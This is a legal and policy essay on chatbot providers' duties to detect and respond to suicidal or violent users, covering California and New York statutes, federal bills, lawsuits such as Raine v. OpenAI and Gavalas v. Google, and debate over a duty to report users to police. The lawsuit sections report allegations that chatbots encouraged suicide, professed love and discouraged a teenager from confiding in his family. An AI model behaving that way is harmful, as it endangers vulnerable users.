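California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or office work. OpenAI and Anthropic sell ChatGPT and Claude as general assistants, but the law probably covers both because people also use them for company. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a provider may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicidal content. Under that protocol, the provider must refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, but it does not have to tell anyone else.

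SB 243 gives further protection only to users whom the provider "knows" are minors. The provider must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take reasonable measures against sexual images. The law does not mention what a provider ought to have known, so a company that never asks about age has fewer duties than one that does.

From July 2027, providers must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, without identifying any user. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of the law would instead have required providers to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The second figure would have measured the product's behavior directly. The number of referrals is harder to interpret because it can rise when more users are in distress or when a company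 makes its classifier more sensitive.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the bill and praised it in a letter to Newsom because it "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media".

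Adam's Law drops SB 243's test of whether the provider knows a user is a minor. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those protections include a default limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, and a provider that treats everyone as a child may not lift the limit for a user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. Few companies will want to cut off paying adults after two hours, so treating everyone as a child is a less practical way to avoid age checks than it is in Britain.

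Most providers will therefore determine age. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, makes operating systems ask for an age or birth date when someone sets up a device, then pass an age bracket to any app that requests it. Users don't have to show a document. An app that receives the signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range, so its provider cannot later claim not to have known it. If the provider has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must rely on that information instead, which for a chatbot could come from the user's conversations.

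In California, a chatbot provider's duty to respond to a child's risk of suicide or self-harm begins only when the provider determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that the child will attempt either. The provider must then either notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notice would not put the child in danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) described a stronger duty, reporting that a provider will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An earlier version of the statute required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of any "substantial risk", according to the California Legislature analysis of that version.

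The choice between the two responses affects record-keeping. A provider that notifies a parent must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. A provider that offers the crisis line has no such duty unless it learns that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, in which case it must also tell a parent if practicable. On a literal reading, the law therefore requires providers to preserve less evidence when they offer the crisis line.

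Other parts of the law limit what providers collect and use. By default, a child's chatbot cannot carry memories from one conversation to the next, and companies may not sell what a child tells it. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that amendments made days before the final vote narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, and that it was unclear what role OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played in those changes.

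The two laws also appear to leave a six-month gap. The clause that deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws do. The provisions that replace those duties begin on 1 July. Until then, a provider appears to have no statutory duty in California to remind a teenager to take a break.

### New York

New York's first law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. It has no special rules for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quoted a campaigner who called it the strongest law of its kind in the country.

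The new law prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, claim a personal relationship, offer personal opinions, flatter, or encourage secrecy or self-harm. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, telling a 15-year-old that her essay is good might count as flattery.

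The definition of a protected minor requires "actual knowledge", but companies gain no advantage from not asking users' ages, because they may offer the prohibited features only if the user is not a known minor and they have used an approved method to establish that. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected to an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the age-check mandate contradicted the knowledge standard. The mandate does make the standard close to redundant, though a company that removed all twelve features for everyone would not need to check anyone's age.

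New York's rules on age checks are stricter than California's. Until the attorney general issues regulations, a provider may accept a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. The provider must offer more than one method of checking age, at least one of which must avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. It must delete the information immediately after the check. The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation, as well as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

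One of the twelve prohibitions could hinder monitoring. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor disclosed about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. Legislators presumably wanted to prevent manipulation, since a chatbot that remembers a child's sorrows can exploit them. But a classifier that tracks a teenager's distress over several weeks to detect deterioration may breach the same clause. The new law contains no duty to alert parents or the police.

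### The other states, and what a provider must know

Most companion chatbot laws protect minors when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. The "reason to know" standard, called constructive knowledge, reduces the advantage of not asking users' ages. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado and Georgia go further by requiring "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, although Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk that a child will reach sexually explicit features. Connecticut's law focuses on the product, barring providers from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, which makes testing before release important.

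State laws on crisis detection have been expanding. Washington's covers eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Several others cover severe emotional crises or violence towards other people. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, clinical expertise must shape the further intervention when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. To notice this, a provider has to connect a user's message with earlier ones, which is more intrusive than checking each message on its own.

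Companies have tried to influence these definitions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found careful wording in similar bills in several states about when the rules for children apply. A Hawaii bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and an Arizona bill covered only account holders who were minors. A safety advocate called such provisions a "technical loophole", because a company might avoid the rules even if it had good reason to think that someone using the service without an account was a child. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected, on different grounds. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

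### Congress

The closest thing to a national duty of care is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that, as introduced in 2025, would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent listed harms to minors. One clause specified that the bill did not require platforms to verify ages or collect new data about minors. The bill mainly covered services built around users' posts, messages, games or video, so a standalone chatbot fits it as poorly as it fits the British Act.

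A Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA on 5 August 2026, sending it to the full Senate (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House had already passed its own bill, and the two chambers must reconcile them. The committee advanced four measures in all, some of them about chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

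The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, deals with chatbots directly. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age by more than a typed birth date. It would also make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Congress had enacted neither bill by the end of November 2026. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a third, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

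A federal law could also reduce providers' duties. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law might displace everything in California and New York described above.

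### Negligence and defective products

Families who sue providers mostly combine negligence claims with strict product liability claims. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused the injury, however careful the manufacturer was. The defect can be a manufacturing error, a flawed design, or a missing warning.

A company's monitoring records matter differently in defective design and negligence claims. To prove a defective design, a plaintiff can point to features such as a chatbot that professes love, or that continues a conversation about suicide when it should stop, without showing that the company had noticed this particular user. In a negligence claim, the company's own flags may be the best evidence that it could foresee the harm. Collecting them therefore creates a legal risk for the company, but so does failing to collect them if a court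 decides that a reasonable company would have looked.

American courts have long hesitated to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to identify wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a book. Providers argue that a chatbot's replies are more like the guidebook than like a faulty appliance.

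### The lawsuits

The first major test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in Florida in October 2024 against the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims were mainly about design and missing warnings, and did not depend on showing that the company had ignored an internal alert.

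In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties settled in January 2026, along with families in similar cases, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

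The company's own detection of self-harm messages is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after his death at 16. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both sides' figures are right, the classifier and the referrals worked roughly as SB 243 would later require but did not prevent his death.

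The complaint in *Gavalas v. Google* is similar but concerns an adult. Jonathan Gavalas's father filed it on 4 March 2026, claiming strict product liability and negligence. He alleges that the Gemini chatbot presented suicide to his son as a way for the two to "be together". His main evidence of what Google knew is the 38 flags on the account. Lior adds that the son had uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself in tears, declaring his love for the chatbot. But the flags were for "sensitive content", which may include much that is harmless, and 38 automated flags that no employee read are weaker evidence of knowledge than one that a reviewer escalated.

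The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have that stronger kind of evidence, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's account and decided against telling the police. Their difficulty is showing that OpenAI owed them a duty. They were strangers to the company, so they need a court either to find a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff* or to accept that ChatGPT's replies helped create the danger. Before reaching that question, the court has to decide OpenAI's request to have the claims heard in British Columbia. Moving the case there could limit any award, because the Supreme Court of Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. The most recent ruling, on 3 December 2026, concerned only the release of the conversations.

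State attorneys general have the easiest legal route because they don't have to prove that a company owed a duty to any particular victim. Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, so a state can win by showing that a company described its product as safer than it was. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, alleging that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Levy reported that the eight accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. Their complaints include claims that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at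 OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

Plaintiffs who win a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, though a state can usually continue to enforce its regulatory laws.

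### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people rarely succeed in suing social networks over other users' posts. The protection applies even when the service knows about the harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune from a suit over malicious hoax posts even though the victim had repeatedly complained to it.

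Section 230 does not protect a service from claims over content that it helped to create or develop. A chatbot's replies come from the provider's own model, so many lawyers think the law gives providers little help against claims about those replies. The two legislators who drafted it have publicly taken the same view. The opposing argument is that a model recombines text that other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Garcia case, but OpenAI listed it among its defences in Raine.

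A claim that a company should have reported a user is different, because the dangerous words were the user's. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Corley has reached different results in two relevant cases. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), rapists had used a networking website for models to find victims, and the woman who sued alleged that the owner knew and gave no warning. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, since the owner could have warned users without removing or editing anyone's posts. But the owner had allegedly learned of the danger from an outside source, whereas OpenAI learned of it by monitoring. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from someone he had met on a social website. The court held that the website was immune and that it owed him no duty of care, because its features had not created the risk.

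### What federal law permits providers to disclose

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a court that accepts a duty to report still has to reconcile that duty with the Act, whose emergency exception permits disclosure but does not require it. Congress added the exception after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It originally required a reasonable belief in an immediate danger, but in 2002 Congress changed this to a good-faith belief in a danger.

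The exception lets providers disclose contents to the authorities but not to private people. A therapist under the *Tarasoff* rule can telephone the intended victim, but a provider that did so would reveal the substance of a user's messages to a private person, which the Act forbids without consent or another exception. Alerts to parents or chosen contacts avoid the problem if the user has agreed to them in advance, which is one reason linked accounts are convenient for companies. Under a clause in Adam's Law, providers need not take any action that would violate federal law.

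If a provider knowingly and unlawfully discloses a person's messages, that person can sue it for at least $1,000. A state duty to report would add a penalty for failing to report.

### Reporting without searching

The duty to report child sexual abuse material comes from section 2258A of the federal criminal code. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse that passes them to the police. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The section expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material, though most big companies do search for it.

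Congress had a constitutional reason to leave the searching voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and courts generally require a warrant before officials read private messages. It does not restrict a private company that searches its own systems for its own reasons and gives the police what it finds. If the government compels the search, however, the company may become its agent, and a defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence. The amendment can apply even without compulsion. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that federal rules authorised but did not require private railways to conduct, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made its preference clear.

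*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) showed how far this reasoning can extend online. AOL's software matched one image in Walter Ackerman's email to the fingerprint of a known abuse image, and AOL forwarded the email to the National Center. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments, three of which AOL's software had not matched. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that the Center was a governmental entity or agent and that it had searched further than AOL had. The ruling did not make AOL an agent of the state. Courts have repeatedly refused to treat companies that scan by choice as state agents, partly because section 2258A expressly imposes no duty to search. Ackerman's conviction stood because the courts found that the Center had acted in good faith.

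A state law that ordered chatbot providers to scan conversations for threats and send the results to the police would invite the Fourth Amendment objection that section 2258A avoids. Defendants would raise it more often as the law led to more prosecutions. The existing companion chatbot laws mostly avoid this objection because, after detection, they require only a hotline number or a message to a parent. It is less clear whether a negligence duty created by courts counts as government compulsion, and Lior warns that an overly broad duty might lead to searches that violate the Fourth Amendment.

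A company that wants its referrals to hold up in court has a reason to let its employees read users' conversations first. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images by their digital fingerprints, but nobody at Google had viewed them. An appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. The reasoning in *Wilson* would apply with more force to a conversation that a classifier judged to be threatening, because a classifier's prediction is far less certain than a fingerprint match.

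### The First Amendment and age checks

Age checks raise a different constitutional question, because they make adults prove their age before they can read or speak. For years courts struck down most such laws. The Supreme Court changed direction in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), upholding, by six votes to three, a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that adults have no right to avoid proving their age to see it, and that the burden on adults was incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a state to satisfy than the strict scrutiny used in earlier decisions.

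*Paxton* supports age checks for chatbots that generate pornography. It offers much less support for New York's law, which requires age checks before a chatbot may flatter a user or express an opinion, because minors have a right to receive most speech that is not sexual. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age verification on social media for the time being, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. New York might reply that its law regulates product design and that a chatbot has no opinions to protect. Judge Conway's caution in *Garcia* gives that reply some support, but users also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it.

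California's rules may be the first to be challenged in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to rule on the age checks in the state's earlier law on social media feeds because the checks were not due to begin until 2027. Adam's Law relies on the same checks when the device signal doesn't establish a user's age, so a new challenge to them could also affect chatbots.

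## The case for a legal duty to spot dangerous users and alert others

None of the laws described so far requires a chatbot provider to tell the police that a user seems to be preparing to kill someone. After Tumbler Ridge, many people concluded that a law should. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had made a "colossal, horrific mistake" by keeping quiet, according to CTV News' *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge*. He asked Sam Altman to join him in calling for a national "duty to report" with a minimum threshold for all AI companies, according to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*, and OpenAI agreed to help develop the standards. The bereaved families are asking an American court to find that this duty already exists. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has made the most detailed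 legal argument for such a duty.

### Searching, acting and reporting

People who call for a "duty to warn" often treat three separate obligations as one. A duty to search would require a provider to look for dangerous users. A duty to act would require it to respond to those it finds, such as by interrupting the conversation, closing the account or offering a crisis line. A duty to report would require it to tell the police. A legislature can impose any one of these without the others.

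British Columbia's lawsuit involves all three. The security commentator Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, found that the province's eight claims have the same headings and order as the first eight in a family's earlier complaint. One claim is that OpenAI failed to warn the police, which concerns reporting. Another, negligent entrustment, is that it supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse, which concerns acting. But OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting, so that claim also depends on how hard a company should look for banned users who return.

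Canada's federal government separated the three in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced in June 2026. According to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the bill gives providers no general duty to search for harmful content. If a chatbot user expresses an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The provider does not have to tell the police, but it must publish its criteria, "if any", for doing so, along with statistics on the notifications it has made.

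In practice the bill still requires some detection, because a service cannot interrupt a conversation about killing unless software recognises it. But software can check each message separately, without keeping a file on the user or showing the text to an employee.

In the spring, Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) noted reports that Canada's AI minister might press companies to report more from private chats. The government left a reporting duty out of its online safety bill. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026),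 so a reporting duty could still be added.

| Rule or proposal | Search | Act | Tell the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companion chatbot laws | Yes, for suicidal thoughts and sometimes for violence | Yes, usually by offering a crisis line | No |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | No | Only by reporting | Yes, through the National Center |
| California's statute for therapists | No | Yes, by protecting the intended victim | Yes |
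| Canada's Bill C-34 | No general duty | Yes, by interrupting and offering a crisis service | No, but the provider must publish any criteria |
| Lior's proposal | No | Yes, after a flag and human review | One possible response |

### Lior's proposal

Lior starts from the principle behind *Tarasoff*, that the law may require someone to act if they have special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it. In her April 2026 essay, she asked whether AI companies should owe a similar duty when they determine that a user seriously endangers themselves or others. A company might respond by restricting the account, contacting the user's chosen emergency contact or, in extreme cases, telling the authorities. She proposed limiting the duty to conversations that automated systems had flagged. A month later, in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) narrowed the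 duty further, so that it would begin only once software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the behaviour. It could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats.

This approach would let a court avoid deciding whether a chatbot is a product, a service or a form of media, a question that has complicated the other claims against providers. The court would ask instead whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it.

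### What the company already knows

The proposal relies on work that companies already do. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and its staff reviewed it, so in that case such a duty would not have required anyone to read more messages. The families say the messages were far more revealing than a web search. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" said their lawyer, Jay Edelson, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on investigations at OpenAI and had also worked at Google, told the New York Times that a chatbot exchange can make a threat easier to judge because it contains much more than a search query.

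Knowledge alone does not create a duty, though. The therapists in *Tarasoff* owed one because of their relationship with the patient, and the plaintiffs need a comparable relationship between a provider and its users. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, said that a therapist who knows that someone will get hurt has to warn them, and that "one wonders whether that would be appropriate here" to the extent that a person is using chat in place of a therapist (*If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*, Tech Policy Lab, 2026). Calo did not propose a rule, and his reasoning fits a user who confides in ChatGPT about despair or rage better than one who asks it about ammunition.

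Chatbot reviewers are also not clinicians, and even clinicians find violence hard to predict. This is one of Lior's reasons for keeping the duty narrow. A duty to report could be less demanding for reviewers if the police made the final judgement, as Marple wants. He would have providers file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may be linked to crime. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, replied that the police can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable.

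*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in one of the University of Minnesota's law journals, instead proposes a mandatory reporting law under which experts would screen conversations before the police got involved. One reason for the screening is that an unexpected police visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm. The article concedes that such a law may not entirely resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether there was a credible threat of imminent harm. This is a large concession because Tumbler Ridge is the main reason people are asking for the law.

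Advocates also argue that the provider is often the only party able to alert others. That may be true of someone who confides in nobody else, but it was not true in Tumbler Ridge. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI, points out that the police there already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. It concludes that a company with so little context would report too much to be safe. The same facts also support a duty to report, because nobody had all the information and a report from OpenAI would have reached the people who held the rest of it. It is impossible to know whether they would have acted on one more warning.

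### Threats without a named victim

Poddar named the woman he meant to kill, but a chatbot user who talks about shootings in general may name nobody. California's statute for therapists applies only when the victim is reasonably identifiable. Lior acknowledges this difficulty and notes that courts have disagreed since *Tarasoff*. Some ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection between the danger and the particular victim.

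Unidentified victims are a serious problem for a duty to warn, since a provider cannot telephone an unknown person. They are less of a problem for a duty to report, because the police can look into a threat against an unnamed school. But plaintiffs in a negligence case must still show that the company owed the duty to them. If the duty covered anyone a violent user might hurt, almost any victim could sue, and a provider facing that much liability would have good reason to report users very freely.

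### What disclosure costs

A referral seems to take little effort for the company, which already has the text and, if the Stored Communications Act applies, can disclose it under the emergency exception. Most of the burden falls on the user who gets a visit from the police and on the officers who have to find out whether the threat is real.

The families allege that OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because a report would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT (Reuters, *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman*, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a similar accusation in the 30 lawsuits filed in September. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. If the families are right, the claim that disclosure is only a small burden on companies is wrong, but the case for a legal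 duty is stronger, because a company that would be embarrassed by a report should not be the only one deciding whether to make it.

A company that reports a user to avoid a negligence claim may face a privacy claim instead. In South Korea, a provider that voluntarily gives a conversation to the police can end up in a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to satisfy privacy law, according to the lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*. Eby, quoted by paNOW, proposes a "clear and transparent threshold" that protects companies because they are "just following the law". This is a good argument for a statute. It is a much weaker argument for a duty that courts develop case by case, as Lior expects them to, because a company would learn the threshold only after somebody had died and a judge had ruled.

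### What users were promised

Therapists have professional and legal obligations of confidentiality, and *Tarasoff* required them to break a confidence to protect someone else. Chatbot providers have made no comparable promise. Lior argues that weak online privacy, which critics usually call a failure of the law, therefore makes a duty easier to justify for chatbots.

Her argument is in tension with Calo's suggestion. He wondered whether a duty might be appropriate where people use a chatbot in place of a therapist, whereas she thinks a duty is easier to justify because providers do not owe a therapist's confidentiality. A court that fully accepted her point might conclude that the relationship is too unlike therapy to create a duty. People also confide in chatbots regardless of what the privacy policy allows. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* describes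 people as often more willing to speak candidly to a computer, because no human is there to judge them or feel burdened. Such users have not meaningfully agreed to less privacy, even if the terms of service allow disclosure.

### Rules that companies can change

By late February 2026, about two weeks after the killings, OpenAI had changed its policies and said that under the new ones it would have sent the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The law on reporting threats had not changed. Eby has called it unacceptable for companies to make such decisions on their own, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

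OpenAI moved towards more reporting, but it could reverse that change just as easily, perhaps after a wrongful arrest or once attention has moved elsewhere. Other providers' thresholds are hard to discover. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks, including one who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, and has published no threshold for either decision.

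British Columbia is trying to hold OpenAI to its own policies through a claim of negligent undertaking. The province argues that OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. Sharma notes that the court may ask whether the authorities or the public relied on that undertaking, which would be hard to show if few people in Tumbler Ridge had heard of it. Even if the claim succeeds, other companies could limit their liability by promising less.

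### Whether ignorance pays

정 calls it a paradox that a provider may bear more responsibility if it looks at its users' conversations than if it sees nothing. In another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI can still dispute that it had a duty, but it will find it harder to say that it could not have known, because its staff reviewed the shooter's first account. A company comparing these cases might decide that it is safer to have fewer staff reviewing conversations.

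Lior recognises this incentive and replies that courts would probably reject wilful blindness, given the clear evidence that serious harm is already occurring. They might, but to hold a company responsible for what it chose not to see, a court has to decide how hard the company should have looked. That amounts to a duty to search, which her proposal was supposed to avoid. Wilful blindness is also hard to recognise in practice, because a company can make its classifier less sensitive or employ fewer reviewers and honestly say that it did so to spare harmless users from false positives.

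Her limit to flagged conversations has weaknesses too. The software still has to process everyone's messages to flag a few. Lior predicts that companies would make unflagged conversations inaccessible to appeal to users who care about privacy, but her duty would not require this. The company also decides what counts as a flag, and may define it very broadly. In April she presented the Gavalas case, with its 38 flags for sensitive content, as a strong case for a duty to protect. Under her May version, Google would have owed Jonathan Gavalas no duty unless a person had reviewed his behaviour. The later version protects privacy better, but it gives companies a reason not to have anyone review flags.

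Providers cannot switch detection off, because the American companion chatbot laws require them to detect suicidal users and, in several states, violent ones. But providers can mostly satisfy those laws with software that displays a hotline number. A legislature could fix much of this weakness by requiring a person to read every flag above a stated level of severity. It would then have to set that level for hundreds of millions of users, whereas the therapists in Lior's comparison each see dozens of patients. In the United States, defendants could also argue that the company's reviewers were searching their messages on the government's orders.

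## The case that such duties turn providers into watchers of their users

If the law required a person to read every serious flag, companies could no longer protect themselves by leaving flags unread. But strangers would also read many more private conversations, nearly all of them written by people who will never hurt anyone. Civil liberties groups expect almost any legal duty to spot dangerous users to have this effect, whatever its drafters intend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wrote to two senators in August 2026 about four bills on children's safety online. Its letter, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), warned of "more legal pressure for platforms to monitor and restrict lawful speech". In Britain, Big Brother Watch campaigned on similar grounds against the bill that became the Online Safety Act. The Canadian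 law professor Geist (2026) applied the argument to Tumbler Ridge, writing that liability over police reports would end up "effectively encouraging heightened corporate surveillance".

### Who pays for a mistaken report

Supporters of a duty of care say it makes companies answer for the harm their services do to other people. Smith (2018), in *Take care with that social media duty of care*, objected that a duty covering harmful speech itself harms other people, because companies will protect themselves by suppressing lawful speech. The same objection applies to police reports, as a small model shows.

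Suppose that software has flagged a user. Let p be the chance that this user will seriously hurt someone, and c the company's own cost of making a report. Let L be the company's expected liability, meaning what it can expect to pay if it stays silent and the user attacks, allowing for the chance that it wins in court. Assume that a company that reports the user cannot be sued. If the company thinks only of its own money, it reports when

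p × L > c

For everyone taken together, the sum is different. Let B be the average value of the harm that a report prevents when the user really is dangerous. Let W be the loss when the user is harmless, which includes distress, legal bills and wasted police time. A report does more good than damage when

p × B > c + (1 − p) × W

Because W appears only in the second sum, the company reports some people whom it would be better to leave alone, unless something else holds it back.

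All the numbers in this example are invented. A report costs the company $200, and its expected liability for an attack is $10 million. An attack does $50 million of harm and a report has a one-in-five chance of preventing it, so the benefit of reporting, B, equals the company's liability of $10 million. A mistaken report costs the user and the police $5,000. The software flags 10,000 people, one of whom will attack someone, and nobody can tell which.

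In this example, reporting a flagged person costs the company $200, while not reporting them carries an expected liability of $1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 million. The company therefore reports all 10,000 people, spending $2 million to avoid $10 million of liability. Reporting also costs the police and the 9,999 people who would not have been violent about $50 million, so the total cost is about $52 million for a benefit worth $10 million. The company would report anyone whose chance of violence is above 1 in 50,000, but reporting is worthwhile for society only above about 1 in 1,900.

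The result depends heavily on W, which varies widely. A polite visit is a small burden on a harmless person, but some reports lead to prosecution. The woman in the Florida case faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*), which can mean up to 15 years in prison there. Her case may not have been a mistake, since nobody knows what she would have done.

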